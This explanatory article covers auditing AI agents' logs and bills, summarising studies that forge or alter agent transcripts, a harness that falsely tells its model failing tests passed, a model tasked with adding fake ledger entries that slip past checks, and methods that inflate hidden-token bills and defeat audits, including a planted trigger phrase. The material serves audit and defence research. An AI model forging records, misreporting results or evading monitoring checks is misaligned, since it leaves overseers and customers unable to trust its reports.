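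The audit covers only frameworks with public source code, which excludes Claude Code. Models did the scoring, and people checked only part of it. Two people re-judged 33 scores for other properties and agreed with 26, just under the 80% minimum the researchers had set. People also re-judged the 31 scores on which a second vendor's model disagreed with the first. Only one of those scores concerned a checkable record, and the reviewers confirmed that aider had none. A separate model rechecked every negative score for overlooked files and found no qualifying record. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports a related weakness in three command-line agents, which write their transcripts to files that their own tools can change. All three accepted a forged record when they resumed a session.

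### What readers of a single record missed

A second record is needed only if careful readers can't spot a false record on its own. To test whether they can, Dai and colleagues made altered copies of 115 records, deleting a message in 46, changing one in 28 and adding an invented one in 41. They refined the alterations until a model that saw both copies side by side could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Three models and a panel of twenty people then judged altered and clean copies without seeing the two together.

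| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% is less impressive given how many clean records it also flagged. On the copies with the smallest alterations, it flagged 97% of the altered records and 83% of their clean originals, so it mostly called these records altered whether or not they were. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives an extreme example of the same problem. A model that was given only a user's request and the agent's final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs containing each of four kinds of fault. None of these faults affected the reply, so the model couldn't have detected them, and it flagged the fault-free versions of the same runs equally often.

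When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of those four kinds and flagged none of 100 clean runs. That's encouraging for anyone who uses a model to review an agent's work, but those faults were visible in the steps, and a deleted message leaves much less evidence. In the *Hearsay* test, DeepSeek flagged 22% of the copies with a deletion and 20% of the clean ones.

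The readers were much better at working out what had gone wrong in the code. Given the harness's record, the failing test's output and the final code changes, the three models identified the right fault in 74% to 91% of runs. They also overrated their evidence, classifying 87% to 96% of the passages they cited as resting on more than the agent's own words, while a mechanical check of who wrote each passage put the share at 41% to 69%. Only 16% to 22% of the citations pointed to material from outside the harness. A confident and correct diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that the record behind it is complete.

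Asking a more direct question helped detect one kind of falsehood. In 14 of the 28 runs where the harness wrote a false record, it added a claim that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. When asked whether each record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 of these. It also rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, so it could barely tell records with omissions from honest ones.

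### What two-way comparison found

*Hearsay* compares the records message by message, where a message is the text of a model's reply, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool's output. One check looks in the harness's record for each message in the ledger, which reveals omissions from the harness's record. A reverse check looks in the ledger for each message in the harness's record, which reveals inventions and changes.

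Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code that divides the file into messages. Most formats also need a list of exemptions for text that the harness properly writes without sending it to the model. An exemption depends on where the text appears in the record, never on its wording. The exemptions serve the same purpose as the explained categories in the September table, but the software applies them automatically.

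The simplest test used 28 false records written during a run. All 28 had passed the harness's own hash-chain check, but comparing the two sets of records caught every one. The later tests, like the reader tests, used altered copies.

| Test | Alterations found | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| The harness writes falsely during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| First model's records, which the researchers used to write the rules | 98 of 115 | Not a fair measure, since the check could see each original |
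| Second model's records, new to the rules | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 with all exemptions |
| Third model's records, with all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The number of false alarms in the second model's records depended heavily on the exemptions. There were 37 at first, 27 of them from SWE-agent. Most occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic doesn't contain it. The researchers had anticipated this for one format, and they extended the exemption to two others after seeing the records. That left one false alarm, but the drop doesn't show how well the exemption would work on new records, because the researchers extended it to fit these false alarms.

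The third model's runs are better evidence because the researchers committed the rules and exemptions before the first run. The comparison found all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 changes and 29 of 30 omissions, and the reverse check raised no false alarms. The missed change was in a final tool output, which the ledger of model traffic does not record.

Rules that flag nothing might be too loose. To test this, the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a run on a different task, and the reverse check flagged all 199. The true false-alarm rate could still be above zero, even though 84 records produced no false alarms. By the sampling formula, a true rate of 3.5% would have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm in 84 independent records, so rates somewhat below 3.5% remain plausible. The records also weren't fully independent, because they came from repeated attempts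 at the same fourteen tasks.

The result for the two added harnesses, cline and opencode, depends on a correction to the scoring. The preregistered scoring script couldn't read opencode's database export properly and found only 3 of opencode's 8 omissions. The figure of 52 uses a corrected reading that found all 8. Under the original script, the total would be 47 of 56.

The wholesaler can expect a similar pattern. The first month's comparison will probably leave many harmless records unmatched, and staff will write exemptions for them. September's results would then make the process look better than it is. The first real test would be in October, after the exemptions are frozen on 30 September.

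Khatchadourian ran a smaller test with a similar outcome. Two small models carried out 48 runs on invented accounting cases, and software then deleted the first tool call, or all of them, from copies of the records. A check of the file format accepted every damaged copy, even the empty ones. A check for the tools each task required caught 24 of 48, because in the other cases the tools were optional. Comparing repeated runs caught none, because every repeat had lost the same calls. Comparing the records with a list kept by the component that ran the tools caught all 48 and flagged no unaltered record. But that component ran in the same process as the recorder, so a fault that affected both could have gone unnoticed.

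### SWE-agent's missing replies

Comparing the records also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. Dai and colleagues first noticed SWE-agent's dropped replies when they ran the check for omissions on untouched records. In its 28 SWE-agent runs, the third model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the saved record.

Sorting the 37 by cause worked much as it did in the September example. SWE-agent had rejected 21 because they shared a reply with other calls and 14 because they included an argument it doesn't accept. The other two remained unexplained. The agent's behaviour was reasonable, because SWE-agent had reported the rejections to the model and the model adjusted its next reply. Someone reading only the saved record would have seen the adjustment but not the reason for it.

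The missing calls affected 19 runs, but the check flagged only 15 of those runs under the thresholds fixed in advance. Those 15 don't count as false alarms in the table because the entries really were missing.

### When the harness misinforms its own model

A ledger of model traffic can show what the harness sent the model, but not whether it was true. Dai and colleagues modified mini-swe-agent so that whenever the task's test failed, the harness replaced the result with a pass before it reached the model or the harness's record. The false result appeared in both the harness's record and the ledger's copy of the model traffic, and the two matched perfectly.

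The monitor on the machine still had the true exit codes. An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and a failing test returns a different one from a passing test. In 11 of the 14 runs, a test failed and the harness replaced the result. The exit codes exposed all 11 and raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs. In two runs, the agent finished without repairing the fault. Claude Sonnet 5, reading only the harness's record, correctly said that both faults remained. When it also had the ledger, it said that both were fixed. Two runs are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that a second record containing the same falsehood can make a reader more confident in it.

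If the wholesaler's harness told the model "booked" after the courier had refused, only the courier's records would contradict it.

### Who controls the ledger

The comparison also assumes that the harness can't alter the ledger or reach the model by another route. In the early runs this was only an assumption. For the third model's runs, the researchers gave the harness no network access except through the proxy and separated its database permissions from the monitor's. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

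The operator runs both the harness and the ledger, so it could still rewrite the ledger. The model provider's stored copies guard against this. In those runs, they matched the ledger for all 708 calls, and the comparison gave the same results when it used them instead. For cline and opencode, however, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, about 73%. Those copies all matched the ledger, but the other 158 calls had no outside confirmation. A wholesaler that relies on the developer's copy should request a few days' worth of calls early on and count how many it gets.

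Dai and colleagues also gave a model the comparison rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add a false entry to each of 100 records without the comparison catching it. The original rules caught 65 of the 100, so the figures for scripted alterations overstate how well those rules would do against someone who has studied them. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers changed one line of the rules. The revised rules caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but they also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records that the original rules had passed.

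### From short coding tasks to a dispatch agent

The study covers five harnesses, fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, and one operator, the research team itself. A dispatch agent that runs all day would produce longer logs, with more retries, restarts and software updates, and so more leftovers to explain. A script made all the alterations except the false records written during runs, and a person trying to hide a particular booking might make different ones. The paper is a preprint, although the researchers registered most of their predictions in advance and list the ones that failed.

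Comparing records was easier in the tests than it would be for the wholesaler, for two reasons. The ledger held the exact text that passed between harness and model, so the software could match messages word for word. A courier's log holds a reformatted version of the request, so matching relies heavily on the shared identifier and the hash of the original request. The researchers also controlled both sets of records, whereas the wholesaler has to wait for the courier to send its file.

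The ledger itself takes few resources to run. The software has about 230 lines, not counting the rules for each format, and is built from standard parts. The proxy added a median of 1.2 milliseconds to each model call. The ledger should need about 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, because it keeps a copy of each record and a little extra data. It actually used 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their entire file at every step and the ledger saved each version. A firm would probably spend the most on staff time to explain the leftovers, which the study didn't measure.

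## Deciding what a match, a mismatch or a gap proves

The September comparison left four of about 10,000 entries unexplained. How much they matter depends on what the wholesaler has claimed. They hardly affect a claim that the agent usually logs its bookings, but nobody can confirm that a person approved every booking until someone finds the missing grants. Zhao therefore starts with the claim and asks whoever makes it to settle four things before anyone opens a log.

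### Making a claim checkable

A claim about an AI system has to name the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails because it names no policy.

Zhao's email case, a teaching example constructed without running an agent, starts from a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email". The checkable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, described earlier, a signed-in person must first approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count. Checking the claim requires the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

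The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets one approval cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. The agent could paste a confidential paragraph into the body of an unapproved email, and the firm would still pass the check. So a buyer should ask for the full wording of any such promise.

Setting the rule in advance also stops people from adjusting it to fit the results. If the wholesaler found a £54 booking before setting the rule, someone might decide that the £50 limit had never included tax.

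### Three verdicts

Zhao's decision rule has three possible results:

- Contradicted: the records show that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the breach consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each action complied.
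- Undecidable: neither of these applies. The auditor has to name the missing record.

*Auditable Agents* applies a similar test to single actions. It proves that if no relevant entry contains a field the policy depends on, nobody can check whether the agent followed the policy, however many events are logged. For example, a log of ten thousand bookings without prices can't show whether the agent stayed within £50. The proof is simple, but it gives the wholesaler a good reason to write the policy before choosing which fields to log.

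A log can also omit the context of an action. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working around the block. The auditor also can't tell whether there was no earlier attempt or the harness failed to record one. The paper treats this as an open problem and suggests that entries marking the start and end of each phase may help.

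### The email case in five states

Zhao takes the March claim through five states of evidence, some of which appeared in earlier examples.

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A. Configuration only | Settings that let the agent email any domain and include an approval step | March claim undecidable, because settings don't record emails |
| B. Three logs agree | A grant, an agent entry and a delivery with the same recipient and attachment hash | This email complied, but the claim needs every other delivery matched too |
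| C. A click without a grant | A confirmation in the agent's chat window, a delivery, and no grant in a complete server log | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D. A lost log | An agent entry with no grant or correlation identifier, and no server log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E. An extra email | A signed agent log that verifies and lists three emails, and a gateway log that lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

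The auditor finds no grant in either State C or State D. In State C, the server's log is complete, so the missing entry shows that nobody issued a grant. In State D, the storage migration destroyed an hour of the log, and somebody may have issued a grant during that hour, so reporting a breach would be a mistake.

Because P-7 allows batch approvals, the grant for an email sent on 6 March could date from several days earlier, so the grant log has to be complete for those days too. If the lost hour in State D came before that email, it could have contained the grant that seems to be missing in State C. Shorter grants make the check easier. If every grant expired at the end of the day it was issued, the auditor would need only that day's log up to the time of the email.

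In State E, the agent may have sent the fourth email outside its logged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. The claim covers only the agent's emails, so an email sent by a person wouldn't contradict it. The auditor could probably settle the question if the gateway recorded which program sent each message.

### Why some claims stay undecidable

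Zhao proves that, in some cases, no decision rule could do better. The proof uses a set of possible histories of the period, each with the records it would leave. A rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

Suppose that in one history the agent sends two emails in March, both with valid grants, and logs both. In a second history it also sends a third email without a grant and doesn't log it. The log is the same in both histories, so a rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

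The auditor needs a record that differs between the two histories, such as an independent gateway log that contains the third email. That log proves only that the agent sent the email, so the auditor also needs the complete grant log to show that nobody approved it.

This standard is strict because a sound rule can never be wrong. An auditor might reasonably think the second history unlikely. Financial auditors also work with samples and tolerate small errors, but Zhao deliberately leaves out sampling and materiality (how large an error must be to matter). The proof rules out certainty from the agent's log alone, but the log can still make one history more probable than another.

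### Three conditions for support

Zhao uses the same argument to derive three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent.

The first condition is coverage, which means the evidence has to rule out an unrecorded action that broke the policy. This usually requires a record that the audited party doesn't write. If such an action could always have happened without changing the independent records, no sound rule can support the claim. The courier's log alone doesn't meet this condition, since it misses bookings with rival firms.

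The second condition is that the independent records show that a person approved the action with the arguments the policy requires. Suppose the wholesaler's policy requires a person to approve every delivery address, but the grants don't contain addresses. If the manager approved Bristol and the agent then booked Bath, the authorization server's log would look the same as if the manager had approved Bath. A grant can still cover several deliveries if it lists their addresses. Zhao prefers this to asking for a click before each action, which may lead people to approve without looking.

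The third condition is that someone tests completeness separately from integrity. If the agent never logged the third email, its signed log and any checkpoints of that log are identical in both histories, so verifying them can't support the claim.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a hash-chained log of a model's training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring, and claims that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. That's too strong for a chain alone, which still verifies if someone cuts off its last entries, or edits an entry and rebuilds the chain from there. The paper's demonstration software reports how many entries it checked and where the first mismatch occurs, so it would accept either change. The wider design allows for signatures and outside timestamps, which would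 make such changes easier to catch.

Unlike the email case, their log records approvals and waivers beside the technical events, with the reason, the person responsible and any limits. If the manager waived the £50 limit for one urgent order, an auditor with only the grants and prices would wrongly report a breach. The policy therefore has to state whether waivers count, and the list of required records has to include them. *Auditable Agents* points out that this log follows the stages of a model's life and doesn't cover an agent's tool calls and retries. The wholesaler could use it for deployment records and keep a separate log of bookings.

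Zhao presents the three conditions as necessary but not sufficient, since an action might still bypass the gateway.

### One exception can refute a claim

Supporting a claim about every action requires evidence about all of them, but a single authenticated exception contradicts it. The 9,988 pairs of entries that agreed in every field in September don't support the claim that a person approved every booking, because three calls at the gateway are still unexplained. But one £70 booking in the courier's log, made by the agent under a strict £50 limit, would contradict the claim that the agent stayed within its limit, even if the wholesaler had lost half of the harness's log.

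A breach that leaves a trace, such as a price, is easier to prove than a missing approval, because the auditor can prove an approval is missing only with a complete log of the approvals people gave.

The verdict is the same whether the agent broke the policy once or 5,000 times, so an auditor should also report the number of breaches and undecidable actions. The wholesaler could also make a weaker claim from the start, for example that at least 99% of bookings had a grant. That would allow for a few errors, but the auditor would still need an independent count of the bookings, because an unknown number of unlogged ones could push the true figure below 99%.

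### Where the assumptions could fail

The proofs assume that independent writers accurately record everything that passes through them, but real systems sometimes don't, as Microsoft's faulty Copilot log showed. A gateway could also log one email twice, which would make the agent's accurate log look incomplete.

Independence depends on who is asking, too. In the email case, the gateway and the authorization server belong to the same firm as the agent, although other teams run them. For a customer who distrusts the whole firm, none of the three logs provides the coverage that support requires. (Record-keepers who agree on the same false entries would defeat the check altogether.)

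Another assumption is that when the server logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it. This would be wrong if somebody had stolen the password. An agent that controls a user's web browser might also be able to open the approval page and click the button, and the server would record the click as the user's. The wholesaler can reduce this risk by requiring approvals on a device that the agent can't reach.

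The model also assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never records one it didn't take. Software can break this assumption, and one booking in the September log had no matching call at the gateway. In State C, people can use the same account as the agent, so the agent's own entry helps show that the agent sent the email. If that entry could be false, an employee might have sent the email and blamed the agent.

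Relaxing these assumptions can't make support easier to establish, because it only adds possible histories that a sound rule has to judge correctly. But a contradiction then becomes strong evidence rather than proof, so the auditor should look for a third record before accusing anyone.

Zhao hasn't tested the method, but suggests doing so by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting fields or whole logs, and signing the shortened logs again. Researchers could then count correct verdicts and false accusations, and time each check. *Auditable Agents* doesn't report a complete audit of a working system either, so it's unclear how well auditors would apply these rules to untidy logs.

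### Who bears the cost of silence

"Undecidable" is the right verdict on a gap, but it can reward bad record-keeping. If the verdict has no consequences, a hosting company whose log would prove a breach is better off losing it. Zhao asks whether a gap should ever count as a violation but leaves the question for discussion.

One solution is to separate the finding from its consequences. The auditor reports that nobody can tell whether a person approved a £70 booking. The contract then requires the hosting company to refund any booking it can't match to a grant, without accusing the company of anything. This seems fair where the company controls the log and could have kept a backup, but it would be harsh if the wholesaler's own staff had deleted the grants.

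Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit trails shift the burden of accountability from outside watchdogs to developers and deployers, which raises the question of who controls access to the logs. Even with better logs, a customer may therefore depend on the firm under suspicion to produce the evidence.

### How courts treat machine records and lost evidence

A civil court can't leave a case undecided, so if the evidence doesn't settle it, the party with the burden of proof loses. Before reaching that point, the court applies rules about which records it will consider and what it may infer from missing ones.

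US federal courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement used as evidence that its contents are true. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records that someone with knowledge made at about the time of the event, as a regular practice of the business. The other side can still challenge how the business prepared them. Courts often treat an entry that a machine wrote without human input as outside the hearsay rule, because the rule concerns statements by people. The question is then whether the system produces accurate results, which a qualified person can certify in writing under Rule 902(13). So the harness logs that Dai and colleagues compare to hearsay may not legally be hearsay. If a log is admitted, the judge or jury still decides whether to believe it and how much weight to give it.

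Under Rule 803(7), a party can use a missing entry as evidence that something didn't happen if the business regularly kept records of that kind and there is no sign that the records are untrustworthy. This resembles State C, but the rule requires regular record-keeping, whereas Zhao requires a complete log. In State D, the other side would have an obvious objection.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic evidence it should have preserved for a lawsuit, because it failed to take reasonable steps, and the evidence can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to cure that harm. The court can presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. Routine deletion before anyone could expect a lawsuit normally falls outside the rule. A copy held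 by the courier could also prevent a penalty by replacing the lost log.

Courts can trust machine records too readily. In England and Wales, they have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. In the Post Office scandal, prosecutors used figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system, to convict hundreds of people who ran local branches. The defendants needed evidence of faults, but the Post Office and its software supplier held much of it.

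### The EU's revised product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives injured people more help with evidence that a manufacturer holds. It treats software as a product and covers products that are placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Some online copies still show the original date of 9 December, which the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrects.

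Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, and damage to property or data, except property used only for work and data used for work. The directive wouldn't cover the wholesaler's loss from a duplicate delivery, but it could cover a homeowner whose AI agent turns off the heating in January, causing a pipe to burst and flood the living room.

The homeowner sues the agent's manufacturer, which has the only log of what the agent did. If the homeowner presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, to the extent necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the evidence to be presented in a form that is easy to understand, so 40,000 lines of raw log entries might not be enough. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from the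 homeowner if it shows that it needs the evidence for its defence.

If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the log, the court presumes that the agent was defective. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if such damage is typical of that defect. The homeowner still has to prove the damage, and the manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

Disclosure may not settle a technical question. If proof is still excessively difficult and the homeowner shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court must presume them. A recital in the directive, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, gives AI systems as an example. The homeowner has to argue that proof is too difficult, but doesn't have to explain how the system's characteristics make it so.

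The disclosure duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so its application to deleted logs is somewhat unclear. If the manufacturer deleted the log a year before the lawsuit, it could argue that it has nothing to disclose. The articles on disclosure and proof don't specify what follows from an earlier deletion. The homeowner might still benefit from the presumption for difficult cases, and the manufacturer would have lost the evidence it needed to rebut that presumption.

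That is a good reason to keep some logs longer than the six-month minimum the AI Act sets for high-risk systems. An injured person has three years to sue after they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. The right to compensation generally expires after ten years.

A business that only uses someone else's agent is usually not liable under the directive. It can become liable as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the product, or if it substantially modifies the agent outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. The disclosure duty applies to the parties in the lawsuit, so the homeowner would need another legal route to get logs from an outside service.

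### Reporting a lost log

Zhao advises reporting the affected actions as undecidable, naming the record that would have settled them, and reporting the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. Writing "we found no unauthorised bookings" would be just as misleading as treating every affected booking as a breach.

Suppose a storage migration on 16 September destroyed an hour of the wholesaler's grant records. The manager had approved bookings up to £50 that morning, and each more expensive booking needed its own grant. The wholesaler's report might look like this invented example.

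| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Missing record | The authorization server's log of grants from 14:00 to 15:00 on 16 September |
| Cause and evidence | A failed copy during the migration, according to the storage system's error log |
| Discovery | The identity team noticed the gap on 2 October and suspended deletion the same day |
| Actions affected | 22 bookings in that hour, which the gateway and the courier both recorded, and one at 16:20 that may have used a grant from the lost hour |
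| Still decidable | 19 bookings of up to £50, covered by the manager's approval at 09:00, which survives |
| Undecidable | Four bookings of £62, £71, £75 and £88, because any separate grants would have been in the missing log |
| Other evidence sought | Access tokens that the courier may have kept, and any approval messages sent to the manager |
| Follow-up | A second copy of the grant log, and a test of that copy before the next migration |

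If the authorization server signed each of the courier's tokens and included the details of the grant, a stored token could show that the server issued the grant before the booking. The wholesaler could then decide some of the four cases without its own log.

The manager may also remember approving the £71 booking. The wholesaler should record that as a statement made in October, not add it to the grant log as if it dated from September. Ojewale and colleagues want the incident record to show when someone detected the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted, what they decided and what follow-up they required. The wholesaler should send the report to anyone who relied on the claim, including customers to whom it promised that a person approves expensive bookings.

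If an agent's log is lost, investigators can sometimes recover a little information from its surviving text. *Auditable Agents* describes a method that adds a hidden statistical pattern to text as a model generates it, so that someone with the key can later work out which of several agents wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed about 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test, with all the agents' identifiers removed, it attributed 21% to 25% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The pattern has to be in place before the log is lost, and it can't show whether anyone approved an action.

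The same paper proposes that developers publish a short card describing their system's records, including what happens when logs are missing. Its sample card covers Aegis, a tool the same research group built to check and log an agent's calls. According to the card, Aegis has no built-in recovery when logs are missing and depends on outside evidence.

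## Checking the developer's bill and the model it says it ran

Every customer gets a bill, so verifying usage is the most common reason to check a developer's records. This is hard because the developer usually holds the only record of the most expensive usage.

### Tokens and hidden reasoning

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different models split the same text differently. Prices are usually per million tokens, and output costs more than input. Developers often discount "cached" input, meaning input they have recently processed, such as the standing instructions a harness sends with every request.

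Many models also generate reasoning before they answer. The customer pays for these reasoning tokens as output but normally sees only the answer, perhaps with a short summary of the reasoning. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Token Inflation* (2026) that developers have reasons to hide the full reasoning. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it could help attackers get around safety measures or expose private information.

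Hidden tokens can make up most of the bill. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured four OpenAI reasoning models and found 25 to 46 hidden tokens for every token of the answer.

### An invoice with one uncheckable line

Here is an invented September invoice for the wholesaler's dispatch agent, with invented prices.

| Line | Quantity | Price per million | Charge | What the wholesaler can check |
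|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20,000 | None | None | Its own log, matched by the identifier in each response |
| New input tokens | 10,000,000 | £2.00 | £20 | Total input, by running the tokenizer on the text it sent |
| Cached input tokens | 30,000,000 | £0.20 | £6 | Which text it had sent before, but not whether the developer reused its earlier work |
| Visible output tokens | 2,000,000 | £10.00 | £20 | The tokenizer's count for the replies it saved |
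| Hidden reasoning tokens | 12,000,000 | £10.00 | £120 | Only the multiplication |
| **Total** | | | **£166** | The addition |

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, give the formula for the expected charge:

*C* = (*n*_in − *n*_cached) × *p*_in + *n*_cached × *p*_cached + *n*_out × *p*_out

Each *n* is a number of tokens and each *p* is a price per token. Hidden tokens count as output, so *n*_out is 14 million here and the formula gives £166.

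The wholesaler should count its requests from a record kept outside the harness, if it has one. Otherwise, if the harness failed to save some replies, as SWE-agent sometimes did, correct charges for those replies would look false.

If the model generated only 6 million hidden tokens, the correct total would be £106, but the wholesaler's records would look the same. In Zhao's terms, the hidden line is undecidable from the wholesaler's side.

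The wholesaler can't estimate the right number very well either. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* reports that small neural networks predicted reasoning length to within 25% of the true figure for only 20% to 29% of the examples, depending on the subject. Monthly averages are steadier. If hidden tokens per request doubled from 600 to 1,200 while the agent did the same work, the wholesaler would have good reason to ask what had changed. A limit on output tokens per request would also cap the possible loss, although a low limit may cut off the answer.

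### Ways to inflate a bill

The simplest way to overcharge is to report more tokens than the model generated. This can work to some extent even when the text is visible, because the same string can be split into tokens in several ways. A developer could bill "delivery" as two tokens when the model produced it as one.

A developer that expects an audit could pad the reasoning with repeated steps or irrelevant text to account for the extra tokens on the bill. It could also add a hidden instruction telling the model to think in as many steps as possible. The model would then generate the tokens itself, so the count would be accurate even if most were useless. Hoque and colleagues treat unnecessarily long but genuine reasoning as a question of efficiency, which an audit of token counts can't settle.

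Services that run several agents behind one interface can also inflate the bill by splitting a task into more model calls than it needs, letting the agents exchange wordy messages, or charging for calls they never made. The customer sees only the final answer and a larger bill.

### CoIn's check on hidden tokens

An auditor could settle the count by watching the model generate its reasoning, but developers are unlikely to allow that. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, proposed a check that reveals only a small part of the reasoning to a trusted auditor. It works like this:

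1. The developer divides the reasoning into blocks, for example of 256 tokens. Using a model chosen by the auditor, it turns every token and every block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning.
2. The developer joins each token's embedding to that of its block, hashes the result and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes. It sends the root to the auditor.
3. When a customer questions a bill, the auditor starts with a random 30% of the blocks and requests about a tenth of the tokens in each. The developer supplies their embeddings and the hashes that connect them to the root. If it merely overstated the count, it has nothing to supply for the extra tokens.
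4. Two small neural networks score whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. If the scores are too low, the auditor tries more blocks. If it runs out of blocks without a pass, it flags the response, and the customer can ask to see the original reasoning.

Sun and colleagues tested CoIn by adding fake tokens to reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model that shows its reasoning. With three fake tokens for every real one, the better version of CoIn caught up to 94.7% of the inflated responses on average. They report a detection rate of only 40.1% when the developer forges 10% of the tokens.

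If each audit had an independent 40.1% chance of exposing the 10% forger, auditing five responses would expose the forger about 92% of the time. More audits would also produce more false alarms. In separate tests, the two networks misjudged about 12% and 17% of honest samples, although CoIn tries other blocks before it flags a response. A customer should therefore compare a developer's failure rate with the rate for honest responses, rather than treat one failed audit as proof.

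### Why plausible reasoning may not be real

Hoque and colleagues argue that CoIn checks only a proxy for usage. Its networks assess whether the reasoning fits the answer, and a duplicate of a genuine block fits as well as the original. Like the hash chain that sealed false log entries, CoIn's hash tree doesn't show where its contents came from.

To test this, Hoque and colleagues acted as a dishonest developer, using CoIn's own software and a public collection of reasoning traces. By repeatedly appending the whole reasoning trace, they inflated the count by 1,469% on average and still passed the audit. At that rate, a correct $100 charge for reasoning would become $1,569. Rejecting blocks with identical hashes reduced the inflation only to 687%, because changing a few tokens gives a copied block a new hash.

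They also defeated two other kinds of audit:

- PALACE estimates the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer, after training on examples the developer supplies. Hoque and colleagues planted a trigger phrase and false counts in 5.2% of those examples. Answers containing the phrase then raised the estimate by 247% on average, so a bill inflated by as much would have looked normal.
- A statistical audit sees the full reasoning text and tests whether the reported counts run too high over many requests. Hoque and colleagues overstated every tenth request by 10,000 tokens and understated each of the others by 41. After 1,000 requests, the total was 50.85% too high and the test had raised no alarm.

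An auditor can make such fraud harder, though the developer still controls the evidence. When the auditor picked CoIn's scoring network only after the developer had submitted its hash tree, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%.

Hoque and colleagues prefer a meter that the developer can't influence. It could run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about the program it is running. If the reasoning is visible, the meter's signed count would establish how many tokens the reasoning contains. If the reasoning is hidden, the developer could feed the meter padded text, so the protection would have to extend to the model's computation. Hoque and colleagues discuss this remedy but didn't build or test it.

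### TokenProv's signed acceptances

A bill can also be wrong when every token count is right. Suppose the wholesaler reaches its model through a broker, a company that passes requests on to developers. One call costs 2p and another 30p. The broker puts the receipt for the 30p call on the bill twice and leaves out the receipt for the 2p call. The bill still lists two calls, and both receipts carry the developer's genuine signature, but the wholesaler pays 60p instead of 32p.

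*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a system designed to prevent this. The customer first signs a policy with the permitted models, pricing rules and spending limit. The harness gives each call an identifier and passes it to the broker, which passes it to the developer. The two parties to each handover sign it, and the developer's signature shows that it accepted the call. After running the call, the developer signs a receipt with the token counts and the charge.

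The auditor matches acceptances to receipts one to one, then recalculates the total. The broker's bill fails because one acceptance has two receipts and the other has none. This is the same kind of check as comparing harness and gateway logs, with both sides signing each handover. The broker can't hide the missing call by leaving the call's acceptance out of the bill, because the developer also has a copy and can send it directly to the auditor. But the audit can't find a call that the harness and the broker have agreed to hide.

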